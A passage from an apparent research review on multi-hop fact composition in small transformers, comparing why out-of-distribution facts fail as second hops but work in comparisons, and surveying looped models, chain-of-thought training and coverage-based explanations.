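Johnston and colleagues found no such difference between first and second hops. Their models failed whenever training had left out a fact as a first hop, just as they failed for second hops. The wording of their questions may be one reason. The model answers "What was Bob's mother?" after the question mark, so it need not have identified her by the word "mother". But in the three-token chains, the model has to output the answer to a plain fact at the first relation's token. This explanation is untested, and the two sets of models also differed in size, depth and training.

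In a comparison, both lookups behave like first hops because each starts from tokens in the question. Comparing Eve's age with Finn's therefore requires only the kind of lookup that can work for OOD facts.

Comparisons and plain facts order their tokens differently, so a comparison lacks the identical columns that help the first hop of a chain. The model still succeeds on OOD comparisons, so lookups in the lower layers don't always need identical columns. Storing the fact in those layers may matter more.

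### Is the fact missing, or can the upper layers not look it up?

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the upper layers not storing OOD facts. They found that in OOD chains the two states at layer 5 encode the bridge entity and the second relation, just as in ID chains. The upper layers therefore receive the right inputs, so the failure must arise in those layers. This result and the efficiency argument suggest that the facts are missing there, but nobody has searched the upper layers' weights for them.

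*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* attributes the failure to what the upper layers learn. Training on individual facts teaches them to pass on an answer that the lower layers have already found, but chaining two facts requires the upper layers to find an answer themselves.

Two experiments support this description. In the first, the linear formula predicted the final state of plain facts almost perfectly from layer 5, but a similar formula fitted to chains did much worse, because the last column of a chain does not yet contain the answer at layer 5. The second blocked attention again, this time on plain facts. Stopping the "employer" column from using "Boris" in layers 6 to 8 had only a minor effect, while doing so in lower layers reduced accuracy significantly. Plain facts therefore give the upper layers no practice in getting from Boris to Carla.

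The two accounts are mostly compatible. Wang and colleagues identify what the upper layers lack, and the later paper explains why training on plain facts doesn't provide it. The later account is too strong only if it means that the upper layers can't look up facts at all, since they do so in every ID chain the model answers correctly. A better general skill wouldn't solve the problem either, because the facts are random. No rule leads from Boris to Carla, so the upper layers can find her only if their weights store that fact.

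A further experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* is consistent with both accounts. After standard training, the researchers trained layers 6 to 8 on OOD facts, alternating with rounds of ordinary training. These layers received the vectors that represent "Boris" and "employer" at layer 5 in training chains, instead of the tokens themselves. Accuracy on chains with an OOD second hop rose substantially, even though the model had not trained on any such chain. The paper presents this as confirmation that the upper layers had not been trained enough on such vectors. But the procedure also stores the missing facts in the upper layers, so Wang and colleagues would predict the same improvement.

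The accounts would conflict if the upper layers contained the fact but could not retrieve it using the bridge entity. Several findings suggest that the form of the bridge entity matters. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) took the vector that a model produces when its answer is Boris and inserted it where the model would normally process the name "Boris". The model could not then answer the second hop. It had not trained on any chains, so this shows only that learning plain facts does not by itself make the answer and input forms of an entity interchangeable.

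The 8-layer model shows a similar mismatch. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* compares the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 when the model processes a chain with the same entity's vector at layer 1 when it processes a plain fact. Their average cosine similarity was about zero, where 1 means the same direction. He and colleagues combine the two accounts by saying that the deeper layers have not learned to use this internal form of the bridge entity as the starting point for another lookup.

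Placing the second fact in higher layers may not be enough to let a model chain it with the first. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tried this with Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model with 32 layers. They trained only the layers up to layer 12 on who was married to whom, and only layers 12 to 24 on where the spouses were born. Then they trained all layers on some of the chains. The model still answered new chains no better than chance. They suggest that training on separate facts leads the model to represent the bridge entity (here, the spouse) in a form that suits an answer but may not work as the input to another lookup.

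Balesni and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about the small models, because their model may never have learned to chain facts. Each bridge entity in the training chains belonged to two atomic facts and one chain, a ratio of 0.5 chains per atomic fact, far below the values at which small models generalized. They mention this as a possible cause.

Venuto and Venuto studied a small model that did learn to chain. They put a placeholder token in front of plain facts, so that "Boris" and "employer" took the positions of the last two tokens in a chain. Showing only OOD facts in this format did not make them usable as second hops. They became usable when ID facts also appeared in the format and the ID chains stayed in training. Because both tokens are still in the input, the lower layers can answer such an example on their own, so the new position alone does not force the upper layers to learn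 the fact. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the ID facts connect the new format to the second-hop lookup the model learned from chains.

All of this fits a narrower version of the missing-fact account, in which the upper layers store no OOD facts in a form that the bridge entity's vector can retrieve. They might still hold some unusable trace of these facts. Researchers could test this by training the upper layers on true OOD facts and an equal number of invented false ones, both as layer-5 vectors. If the layers learned the true facts faster, they probably already held some trace of them.

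## Does composition generalize once both facts can be read in the same way?

According to Wang and colleagues, comparison works on OOD facts because the model looks up both values in the layers where plain training stores them. If so, composition should also work on OOD facts once the second lookup can use those layers, or once the upper layers hold the same facts. Researchers have tried both, mostly to repair composition rather than to test the explanation. Many of the repairs work at least partly, but several suggest that access to the stored fact is not enough.

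### Running the same layers twice

A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once, so its early and late passes share weights. Given "Ann, teacher, employer", the first pass would find Boris in the "teacher" column. The second pass would bring Boris into the "employer" column and look up his employer with the same weights that answer the question "Boris, employer". The model would therefore need only one copy of the fact, which it could use in either pass.

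Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the last four layers of their model the same weights as the first four. With 2,000 entities and a φ of 12.6, accuracy on chains of two OOD facts rose above zero, though much more slowly than ID accuracy. They show this result only as a curve.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* made the same change and reports figures for a GPT-style model and for one based on Llama, a more recent transformer design. It also tested both designs on real facts about people, from a densely connected part of the Wikidata database with about 15,000 entities. All four models scored at least 99% on the ID test.

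| Looped model and data | Only the first fact OOD | Only the second fact OOD | Both facts OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented facts | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented facts | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata | 98% | 74% | 62% |

On invented facts, the unlooped GPT-style model scored close to zero in the last two columns. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because an appendix to the same paper reports scores of about 80% for the shared-weight model when only the first fact is OOD and about 60% when both are, and does not explain the discrepancy. Deeper looped models did better than a four-layer one, which trained unstably and reached only about 10% on chains of two OOD facts.

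In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of sharing weights from that of adding layers. They trained a four-layer block on the usual network of 2,000 entities and ran it one, two, four or eight times per question. The model that ran it once never answered OOD chains correctly. With two loops, OOD accuracy levelled off after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and with four loops after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as two loops and has twice as many separate layers, stayed at zero.

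Longer training would probably not have helped the ordinary model. The unlooped run in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* made about 46,000 passes over the training data, estimated from its batch size and dataset size, and still failed whenever the second fact was OOD.

Kohli and colleagues propose a different reason for the ordinary model's failure. In their eight-layer model, the bridge entity of an OOD chain became readable only at layer 7 or later, which they suggest is too late to look up the second fact. Wang and colleagues, however, found it at layer 5 in a model of the same size. A late bridge entity also can't explain why chains fail when only the second fact is OOD, because the first fact is then ID and the bridge entity becomes readable early enough.

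Another remedy returns the bridge entity to lower layers without repeating all the layers. *Back Attention* (2025) lets lower layers use hidden states from higher layers, which improved multi-hop accuracy in four pretrained language models on five datasets. According to Venuto and Venuto, Eden Biran and colleagues copied states from later layers into earlier ones and recovered the right answer to up to 66% of the questions that a pretrained model had gotten wrong. Both results fit the idea that the second lookup happens too high in the model, but they are weaker tests of it because nobody knows which facts had already appeared together in those models' training data.

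### The bridge entity must also arrive in the right form

Sharing weights guarantees that the second pass has the stored facts, but that pass may still fail to retrieve them. This is because Boris enters it as whatever vector the first pass produced, not as his token vector, the fixed vector the model assigns to his name.

In the looped model of *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, layers 1 and 5 shared weights, and the two forms became similar. Looping raised the average cosine similarity between the bridge entity's layer-5 vector in a chain and its layer-1 vector in a plain fact from about zero to 0.81. For the second relation, the similarity rose from 0.31 to 0.85. But the match was incomplete. At the end of the first pass, the bridge entity's similarity to its token vector was 0.68, up from 0.35 without looping, and the relation's similarity to its token vector had fallen slightly.

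These measurements show that similarity and accuracy rose together. *DiscoLoop* provides stronger evidence because it changed the form of the bridge entity directly. It trained a two-pass looped model on two networks of 500 entities each, with ten facts per entity, and included chains from only one network. After training, the model could answer every plain fact in a single pass. On OOD chains, the first pass assigned a probability of almost exactly 1 to the correct bridge entity. Yet the model got only 8.3% right, which is no better than finding the bridge entity and guessing among its ten facts.

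The vector that encoded the bridge entity had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 to the entity's token vector. So between the two passes, the researchers took the word that the vector encoded most strongly and mixed that word's token vector into the original vector. With a mix of 10%, OOD accuracy rose to 25.9%, and at about 50% it approached 100%. They changed no weights and did not tell the model the right bridge entity.

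This is some of the best evidence on the question. Changing one vector was enough to produce the answers, so the shared layers must already have held the facts and been able to use them as second hops. This supports the view that composition works when the model can look up the second fact the same way it looks up a single fact. It also shows that "stored in the same layers" is too loose a description of what the model needs.

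The design may explain why this looped model did so much worse at first than the one that reached 84%. Unlike in the usual design, the OOD entities had never served as bridges in training. Training also included only two chains per ID fact (φ = 2), and even ID accuracy stopped at 71.1%.

The researchers built the correction into a new architecture, also called DiscoLoop, which passes on both the hidden state and a blend of token vectors for the words that the state encodes. It scored nearly 100% on both tests. On a version of the task written in English sentences, it scored about 95% on OOD chains, where the ordinary looped model still failed.

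That success does not carry over to every dataset. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested questions whose bridge entity appeared in no training chain. A standard transformer, a looped one and DiscoLoop each answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then designed Baton, a family of looped models that hand the bridge entity to the second pass as a token vector. Two of the three versions answered these questions almost perfectly when training rewarded only the final answer.

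Language models, however, are trained to predict every token in a text. When Zhang and Chen trained Baton that way, its accuracy on the same questions rose and then declined. The decline came from the second hop, even though the model could still recall both facts. A model can therefore lose the ability to chain facts as training continues, even with shared layers and a clean input for the second lookup.

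### Teaching the upper layers instead

If the missing copy is the problem, a model with unshared layers should also chain OOD facts once its upper layers have learned them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports that accuracy rose substantially when layers 6 to 8 were trained on OOD facts as hidden states. This extra training took only 7,750 steps and less than an hour, after a standard run of 3.5 million steps and 263 hours. The upper layers therefore learned the facts easily once training presented them there.

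Two variants in an appendix used token vectors instead of hidden states. In one, the researchers fed all the atomic facts, ID and OOD, straight into layer 5 in an extra step of every training round. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% on chains where only the second fact was OOD. But it fell from over 80% to about 6% where only the first fact was OOD, and reached 4% where both were.

According to the paper, the upper layers were now learning each fact in two ways, from the extra step and from ordinary training, and this interfered with first hops. To reduce the conflict, the researchers trained the lower and upper halves on atomic facts separately and kept only chains in the ordinary training. Accuracy then reached 25% when only the first fact was OOD and 15% when both were, and it stayed high when only the second was.

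The low scores on fully OOD chains probably have little to do with the second hop. In both variants, the score when both facts are OOD is somewhat below the score when only the first is, as expected if most of the errors come from the first hop. The upper layers had learned to look up OOD facts, but often did not receive the bridge entity in a form they could use. Copying the facts to the upper layers can thus replace weight sharing for the second hop, but training the two halves separately does not keep them compatible as sharing weights does.

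Venuto and Venuto kept the architecture and training procedure the same but added training examples that put a placeholder token before an atomic fact. On their small network of 200 entities and 4,000 atomic facts, OOD accuracy eventually reached 100% when all ID and OOD facts appeared in this format.

The model failed on OOD chains in the run without ID facts in the new format. In a run where only some of the OOD facts appeared in that format, it answered some OOD chains. In a run with no chains in training, it failed on both ID and OOD chains.

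At the original scale, a network of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, OOD accuracy began to rise later and had not reached 100% when the run ended. Venuto and Venuto expect that it would with longer training, but they lacked the computing resources to check. Showing only some of the OOD facts in the new format, which had partly worked on the small network, failed on the large one. They did not repeat the run without chains.

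They also did not trace the circuit, so we don't know how the model reaches the right answers. The upper layers may have learned the OOD facts from the new format, as the two-copy account would require. A simple test would be to block the last column's attention to "Boris" in layers 6 to 8. If the upper layers look up "Boris, employer" when a placeholder comes first, this should ruin the answer, whereas it had only a minor effect on plain facts in an ordinary model.

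Changing the data has been less successful in natural language. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tried nine ways of adding to the training text. Their models recalled 97% of single facts and learned to answer new two-hop questions about people who had appeared in two-hop combinations during training, but none of the nine methods helped with people who had not.

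Karmim and colleagues kept whole individuals out of the combined examples, while Venuto and Venuto held back facts about entities that appeared in many chains. This difference may explain why the outcomes differed, although the studies also differed in language, formats and models.

### Writing the bridge entity out

Chain of thought lets the second lookup use the lower layers without changing them. The model first writes "Boris" after "Ann, teacher, employer". This adds a fourth column to the grid, and Boris enters it at layer 0 as an ordinary token. The model then runs all its layers again to predict the next word, so the lower layers can look up his employer. Writing the word also solves the problem of form, because "Boris" then has the same token vector as in a plain fact.

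Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, tested this with the same design as Wang and colleagues, including the 8-layer model and a φ of 7.2. The only difference was that the training chains included the bridge entity before the answer. The model reached near-perfect ID accuracy within about 4,000 steps, compared with roughly 700,000 when it had to answer directly. On chains of two OOD facts, its accuracy was close to 100%, although no OOD fact had appeared in a training chain.

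The logit lens and causal tracing showed two stages. While the model is predicting the bridge entity, that entity becomes readable at layer 3 for ID chains and at layer 5 for OOD chains. While predicting the answer, the model uses the bridge entity and the second relation and ignores the head entity and the first relation, so once it has written "Boris", it only has to look up his employer. Two layers were enough to learn the whole procedure, which makes sense if the model never has to do two lookups in a single pass.

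This result is especially relevant to comparison because the written chain and the comparison both reverse the token order of the plain fact. The chain puts "employer" before "Boris", and a comparison puts the attribute before the names. In both cases, a lookup that starts from tokens still works for OOD facts.

Written steps also changed the effect of φ. Yao and colleagues found that with them, a smaller φ, rather than a larger one, could speed up OOD generalization, as long as φ was large enough for the model to learn the pattern. A likely reason is that the chains still have to teach the model how to use its stored facts, but no longer have to make it store those facts a second time.

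*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes the same point about chains of any length. Its argument starts from the observation that a model applies the same predictor at every written step. A model that has learned to translate from English to French and from French to German can translate from English to German without having seen that pair.

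The chain-of-thought result is consistent with composition failing because of where and how the model has to look up the second fact. It shows that the stored OOD facts and the learned rule are enough for the task. But it can't show which change matters most, because writing the bridge entity gives the second lookup the right layers, the right token vector and a full extra pass all at once. Chain-of-thought training also trains the model to name the bridge entity, which direct training never does.

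### New facts in a model that can already chain

If a looped model can chain OOD facts because it looks up every fact in the same weights, it should chain a new fact as soon as it has learned it. He and colleagues tested this prediction, and half of it failed.

The researchers started with weight-sharing models that had already grokked composition at a φ of 18.0. They invented 2,000 new facts by giving existing entities relations they had not had before, such as a landlord for Boris. They then trained the models further on data that included these facts on their own, 8,000 of the old ID facts, and the chains that could be formed from those 8,000. No training chain contained a new fact.

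The models could immediately use a new fact as a first hop, but not as a second. If the new fact was that Boris's landlord was Dora, and the models already knew Dora's doctor, they could name the doctor of Boris's landlord. When asked for the landlord of Ann's teacher, they often recovered the teacher, Boris, in the middle layers but did not get from him to Dora. According to He and colleagues, second hops need either another long period of grokking or much more training data that covers the new facts and their combinations.

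This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the explanation. The model has learned who Boris's landlord is, it has recovered Boris, and the second pass runs the same weights that answer the direct question. It also correctly looks up older facts about Boris using its internal representation of him. So even with shared weights, there must be something the model still has to learn for each new fact.

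The internal version of Boris may still not be close enough to his token vector. Long training may have made his older facts accessible from both forms, while the new fact is so far accessible only from the token. Alternatively, the problem may lie in how the model first stores a new fact. Access may at first depend on fine details of the token vector, and only later become possible from anything that resembles Boris. The correction from *DiscoLoop* could help separate these possibilities by mixing Boris's token vector into his hidden state before the second pass. If the model could then use the new fact at once, the form of the bridge entity would have to matter, and storage could not be the whole problem.

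Slow integration is also consistent with the original training of these models. They fitted their training data after about 100,000 steps and began to recover the bridge entity in OOD chains over the next 200,000. Accuracy on those chains became stable only after a million steps, so OOD facts also took a long time to work as second hops. The new facts may have been at the start of the same process. If so, the experiment contradicts the claim that shared storage makes a fact usable immediately, but not the claim that it makes the fact usable eventually.

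The later training may also have been poorly suited to that process. If the 8,000 retained facts were a random sample, they would form about 32,000 chains, or four per fact, compared with 18 in the original training. The lower ratio could have slowed the integration of new facts.

He and colleagues shortened the original delay by adding chains that paired each tested OOD fact with an ID fact, with the OOD fact first in some chains and second in others. The model then learned to answer chains of two OOD facts within 300,000 steps, and it recovered the bridge entity every time it answered correctly. They infer that grokking gradually brings more facts into a reasoning route that already exists for ID facts, rather than creating a new one.

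When they added only the chains in which the OOD fact came second, accuracy rose in much the same way, but correct answers no longer came with a correct bridge entity in the middle layers. These models also failed to combine new facts with old ones. High accuracy on OOD chains therefore does not prove that a model found the bridge entity and looked up the second fact. This is a reason for caution about Venuto and Venuto's results with position-aligned facts, since accuracy is their only evidence.

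There seems to be no published version of the matching experiment on comparison, which would teach new values to a model that has already grokked the task. The explanation predicts that a newly learned age should work in comparisons almost at once, whichever name comes first, because both lookups behave like first hops. Every entity in the original design has a value for all 20 attributes, so the experimenters would have to leave some values out of the first round of training and add them later as plain facts. They would also need accuracy clearly above 72.5% on an unbalanced test, since a model could reach that score by using only the value it learned earlier. If new ages needed a second long period of training, comparison and composition would share the same difficulty with new facts, and parallel lookup would not be enough to explain why comparison generalizes.

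## Is parallel retrieval the cause, or some other difference between the tasks?

Comparison and composition differ in more than the order of their lookups, so the contrast between them is not enough to show that parallel lookup is the cause. The most important other difference is that the model has practiced the last step of a comparison but not the last step of an OOD chain. After finding two ages, it compares a pair of values that it compared many times in training, whereas after finding the bridge entity of an OOD chain, it has to make a lookup that no training chain required.

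### What else differs

The "later step" is whatever the model does with the results of its early lookups. In the comparison task, the later step is comparing two values and picking a label, and in the composition task it is the second hop.

| | Composition | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 2,000 entities | 3 labels for each attribute |
| Possible results of an early lookup | 2,000 entities | 20 values |
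| How those results relate to each other | arbitrarily | in order, from low to high |
| Later step | looks up a stored fact | applies a rule |
| Cases the later step can meet | 40,000 | 8,000 |
| Training examples per case at φ = 7.2 | about 7 for ID facts, none for OOD facts | about 16 |

The last two rows follow from the design of the experiments and do not appear in the study by Wang and colleagues. In the comparison task, a case is an attribute with two values, such as age with the values 5 and 14. There are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 cases and about 130,000 training comparisons, or about 16 examples per case on average, so random sampling should leave hardly any case without an example. If the comparing step ignores the attribute and uses only the two values, there are just 400 cases, with about 324 examples each.

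In composition, a case is a bridge entity paired with a second relation, such as Boris and "employer". There is one case for each of the 40,000 atomic facts, and every chain in the original OOD test ends with one of the 2,000 cases that appear in no training chain.

This suggests an alternative to the parallel-lookup explanation. Perhaps a model can use OOD facts whenever its training questions cover every case of the later step, whether or not the lookups run in parallel. If so, the OOD chaining test was harder than the OOD comparison test, because the comparisons were new only in their early lookups, while the chains were also new in their later step.

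Coverage has to be counted fact by fact, because practice with other people's employers doesn't help the model use Boris's employer as a second hop. In *Grokking in the Wild* (2025), Roman Abramov and colleagues instead define the inferred-to-atomic ratio separately for each relation, and argue that without enough multi-hop facts the model never groks that relation. By that count, composition is well covered, because each relation comes second in nearly 1,400 training chains at φ = 7.2.

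### Chains that begin with an OOD fact

The fair counterpart to an OOD comparison is a chain whose first fact is OOD and whose second is ID, because both tasks require an early lookup of a new fact followed by a familiar step. In the earlier experiments, the model eventually answers over 80% of these chains correctly, but almost none whose second fact is OOD. The model can therefore use an OOD fact without parallel lookup, since the second lookup in a chain depends on the result of the first.

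The same result counts against most of the other differences in the table. Chains with an OOD first fact work and chains with an OOD second fact fail, even though both have 2,000 possible answers, 2,000 possible bridge entities, arbitrary facts and a later step that looks something up. These differences may still affect how quickly a model generalizes or how accurate it becomes, but they can't be what makes OOD facts unusable.

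The explanation by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this test if it is about where the model stores facts. The first hop uses the lower layers, where plain training stores every fact, so the model should be able to use an OOD fact there. In composition, this explanation is hard to tell apart from the coverage explanation, because a training chain that covers a fact as a second hop also makes the upper layers store it. The two explanations predict different results only in tasks where the lookups are parallel but the later step is unfamiliar.

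Covering the later step in training is not enough either. When Ye and colleagues reduced the share of ID facts to 50% or 30%, models failed on chains with an OOD first fact and an ID second fact. In larger models and in chains of three facts, the vectors for each bridge entity became consistent early, but accuracy on new ID chains rose only gradually. The early lookup must produce its result in a usable form, and the model must separately learn how to use it.

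Nobody seems to have published the matching test for comparison, with fewer ID facts. At an ID share of 50% and the same φ, each of the 8,000 cases would still have about nine training examples. If OOD comparisons then failed, coverage could not fully explain why they succeed at an ID share of 90%.

### Functional equivalence and coverage

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define coverage exactly in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, in terms of swapping parts of a question that always behave alike.

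Suppose Ann's teacher and Hal's neighbor are both Boris. Training includes the questions "Ann, teacher, cousin" and "Hal, neighbor, cousin", both with the answer Mia. The openings "Ann, teacher" and "Hal, neighbor" are functionally equivalent, meaning they share at least one context (here "cousin") and give the same answer in every context they share. If training also includes "Ann, teacher, dentist", with the answer Omar, a model can swap the openings and answer "Hal, neighbor, dentist" with Omar, even though it never trained on that question.

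The coverage of a training set is its own questions plus every question that one or more such swaps can produce from them. A stricter version requires two openings to share k contexts instead of one, so a higher k means stronger evidence that they are interchangeable.

Chang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 models the same size as the original, using random tables instead of invented people. In their serial task, one table turns the first two tokens into an intermediate result, and another turns that result and the third token into the answer. With 50 tokens, 5,000 examples were enough to cover every ID test question at k = 1, but in practice that coverage was not enough. A model trained on 10,000 examples learned questions with more shared contexts much earlier, and its accuracy on those with few lagged even after long training. Accuracy on questions outside the coverage stayed at chance,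 about 2%.

They also proved how much data full coverage takes. For n tokens, the number of examples must grow roughly as n raised to the power 2.5 − 0.5/k. A rough count shows where this comes from:

1. There are n³ possible questions, so N random examples include any given question with probability p = N/n³.
2. Two openings both appear with the same third token with probability p², so the chance that they share k contexts is roughly (np²)^k.
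3. About n openings lead to each intermediate result, so each opening has about n(np²)^k partners that it can be swapped with.
4. Each opening needs at least one partner, and solving for N gives the exponent.

The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and approaches 2.5 as k grows. For the 8-layer model, Chang and colleagues measured 2.26, close to the 2.25 that the formula gives for k = 2.

### What plain facts add

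The definition compares only questions of the same length, and the standard training in this study contains no plain facts. The definition can also cover the experiments of Wang and colleagues if we treat the plain question as one more shared context. This extension is an inference, but it fits several results.

Suppose Eve's mentor is Boris, and this is an OOD fact. "Eve, mentor" appears in no training chain, but as a plain question it has the same answer as "Ann, teacher". That one shared context brings "Eve, mentor, dentist" into the coverage. At φ = 7.2, two ID openings that lead to Boris share the plain question and, on average, almost three second relations. OOD facts therefore have weaker evidence, which would explain why they work as first hops, but only later than ID facts do.

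The extension also fits two experiments by Ye and colleagues. When they removed the plain ID facts from training, "Eve, mentor" no longer shared any context with an opening used in chains, and the model failed on OOD first hops. When they removed only some plain ID facts and kept the chains that used them, the model could still answer the missing plain questions, presumably because it had learned from the chains that these openings behaved like others whose plain answers it knew.

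Chains with an OOD second fact remain uncovered unless the definition also allows swaps between sequences of different lengths. "Ann, teacher, dentist" and "Boris, dentist" have the same answer, so the data support replacing "Ann, teacher" with "Boris". That swap turns "Ann, teacher, employer" into "Boris, employer", a plain question that the model can answer. A standard transformer doesn't benefit from this, because it would have to do in its upper layers what it has learned to do in its lower ones. A looped transformer can do this, and it answers many such chains after training on the same kind of data.

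So the coverage explanation as stated above holds at most for models whose early and late layers have separate weights. Chang and colleagues treat reusing layers as a different mechanism, shared-operator generalization, in which a model applies one operation at several positions. They limit their claims about coverage to generalization by swapping.

Plain facts matter even more in comparison, because it has only three possible answers, so a shared label is weak evidence that the model can treat two people alike. For 20 equally likely ages, the calculated chance that two random people get the same label against a third person is 62%, although only 5% of such pairs have the same age. In composition, two different bridge entities give the same answer to the same second relation only about once in 2,000 cases. The model therefore probably learns which people it can treat alike mostly from plain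 statements of their ages.

### Parallel lookups followed by an arbitrary table

Parallel lookup is unnecessary for generalization, but it could still be sufficient. PARALLEL 2-HOP, a second task in the study by Chang and colleagues, comes close to testing this. Each question has four tokens. One random table maps the first two tokens to an intermediate result, another random table maps the last two to a second result, and a third random table maps the two results to the answer. As in comparison, neither of the first two lookups depends on the other. But the last step follows no rule, so the model has to learn each entry of the third table.

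The model learned to answer new combinations of entries it had already used in training. Its hidden states resembled those in the comparison circuit. In the middle layers, vectors at the second and third tokens clustered by the first intermediate result, and vectors at the last token clustered by the second. Causal tracing confirmed that the answer depended on these states.

If parallel lookup made generalization much easier, this task should need less data than the serial one as the number of tokens grows. Chang and colleagues measured the exponent of this growth in data for both tasks at three model sizes. They looked for the smallest training set that brought ID accuracy above 99% within 100 passes after the model had fitted its training data.

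| Model size | Exponent, serial task | Exponent, parallel task |
|---|---|---|
| 68 million weights | 2.13 | 2.47 |
| 96 million weights | 2.26 | 2.35 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 2.28 | 2.17 |

The parallel task shows no consistent advantage. The paper's main text gives the parallel task's exponent for the standard model as 2.43 rather than 2.35, without explaining the difference. The researchers located each threshold only to within about 25%, which could shift an exponent by roughly 0.2, so the results can't support finer conclusions. The parallel task also requires learning an extra table, which may hide some benefit of parallel lookup.

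These exponents are only for ID questions. The study's questions outside the coverage can't show whether parallel lookup is sufficient for OOD facts. Each needs at least one table entry that never appeared in training, even on its own, so no model could know it, unlike the OOD facts in the original experiments. The chance-level accuracy outside the coverage also comes from the serial task, not the parallel one.

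### Familiar functions in new sequences

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (November 2026) gives a reason to doubt that covering each step is enough. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues trained small transformers to apply sequences of two to six functions to six-letter strings, using 80% of the possible sequences for training and the rest for testing. In one version, the six functions were random one-to-one tables that replaced each letter with another.

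Models that had to give the final string directly got none of the new sequences right at any length. Yet a random 80% of the sequences should include every function at every position, and six functions applied to 26 letters make only 156 cases per step. Models that learned to write out the intermediate strings were nearly perfect.

The score of zero may partly reflect how the models were trained and scored. Pruthi and colleagues stopped after 100 to 200 passes through the data, when the training loss had levelled off, whereas the composition model of Wang and colleagues needed more than 1,000 to answer nearly all new ID chains correctly. An answer also counted as correct only if all six letters were right, so a model that got each letter right half the time would score less than 2%. The failure shows that coverage did not produce quick generalization, but it does not rule out grokking with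 longer training.

The direct models did much better when a new sequence of functions had the same overall effect as one from training. Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence. Adding a function that changes nothing makes many different sequences equivalent, and accuracy rose to nearly perfect. With ordinary functions, such as sorting letters or keeping only vowels, accuracy on sequences of six functions was 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training and 4% when none did.

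The study also measured module coverage, which compares how often each function appears at each position, or next to every other function, in training and in the test. Accuracy fell as these frequencies diverged, even for models that wrote out their steps. So practice with a function at the position where it was tested helped, but it was not enough for models that answered directly.

Chang and colleagues test a fixed procedure on new inputs, while Pruthi and colleagues test new procedures. Comparison and composition both use a fixed procedure, so composition equivalence applies to them only by analogy. The analogy is still useful. Comparing Eve's age with Finn's is a new question, but once the model has the values 5 and 14, it only has to repeat what it did for other people of those ages. All the tasks in the November study are sequential, so the study can't show whether parallel lookup would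 have helped.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* gives the upper layers extra training, which changes coverage but leaves the lookups serial. This improves performance on chains with out-of-distribution second facts, as the coverage explanation predicts. But the experiment can't separate coverage from storage, and it has no parallel task for comparison.

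A better test would change one difference between the tasks at a time. The table compares the predictions of the coverage explanation with those of a strict parallel-lookup explanation, in which the model can use an OOD fact only if all lookups run in parallel. All predictions are for standard transformers with separate weights in each layer.

| Task | What is new in the test | Parallel lookup predicts | Coverage predicts |
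|---|---|---|---|
| Two lookups, then an arbitrary table | a table entry practiced only on its own | success | failure |
| Chain through one of 20 cities | an OOD first fact | failure | success |
| Chain through one of 20 cities | a city fact practiced only on its own | failure | failure |
| Which film's director was born first? | an OOD fact about a director's identity | failure | success |
| Which film's director was born first? | an OOD birth year | failure | failure |

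The arbitrary-table task would be the most direct test of whether parallel lookup is sufficient. Suppose each person has a code from 1 to 200 for every attribute, and a random table assigns one of 2,000 answers to each pair of codes. The table has 40,000 entries, as many as there are second-hop cases in composition. Training would include every entry as a plain fact, such as "code 5, code 14" and its answer, but 2,000 entries would never be used in questions about people. With about 274,000 such questions, each of the other 38,000 entries would be used in about seven.

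This test would match composition in the number of cases, the practice per case and the number of answers. If the model could use the 2,000 withheld entries after looking up two people's codes, that would mean parallel lookup itself matters. If it couldn't, that would mean comparison succeeds because training has already covered its later step. The test needs the plain table entries, because without them it would have the same flaw as the uncovered questions of Chang and colleagues.

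The city task would still require the model to look up two facts in sequence, but with far fewer possible intermediate results. Each first fact would lead to one of 20 cities, and the model would know 20 facts about each city, such as its mayor. "Ann, birthplace, mayor" would be one of many chains that share the same 400 city facts. With 274,000 training chains, each city fact would appear as the second hop almost 700 times. About 1,900 ID facts would lead to each city, compared with about 19 for each bridge entity in the original design, so OOD first facts should also become usable sooner. If the model could use a city fact in a chain after having seen it only on its own, the small number of intermediate results would matter more than either explanation allows.

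The question about films combines both tasks. The model has to find each film's director, look up both birth years, and compare them. It can process the two films in parallel, but each requires a chain of two lookups. The final step has three labels and a small set of ordered values, like ordinary comparison. If those features made comparison generalize, even OOD birth years should work. If OOD birth years failed while OOD directors worked, the obstacle would be the uncovered birth-year lookup in the middle. The model would first have to answer new questions made entirely of ID facts, since eight layers may be too few for three steps. As in ordinary comparison with 20 equally likely values, only a score clearly above 72.5% would count as success.

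None of these tasks shows whether the model compares values by using their order or by learning a separate answer for each pair. To find out, researchers could remove every training comparison between the values 5 and 14, in both orders and for all attributes, since the model might otherwise learn the answer from heights and apply it to ages. A model that had learned the order could still answer correctly that 5 is less than 14, but one that had learned each pair separately would have no basis for an answer. With 20 values, the model doesn't need the order because training covers practically every pair. With 100 values, there would be 200,000 cases, and the same number of training comparisons would provide less than one example per case.

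## Does comparison generalize in other experiments and in large language models?

Other experiments give mixed results. A small model trained on real places nearly matched the original result on comparison, but models trained on invented biographies often failed to compare people whose details they could recall. Language models trained on ordinary text also give answers that contradict numbers they can produce, though larger models do so less often.

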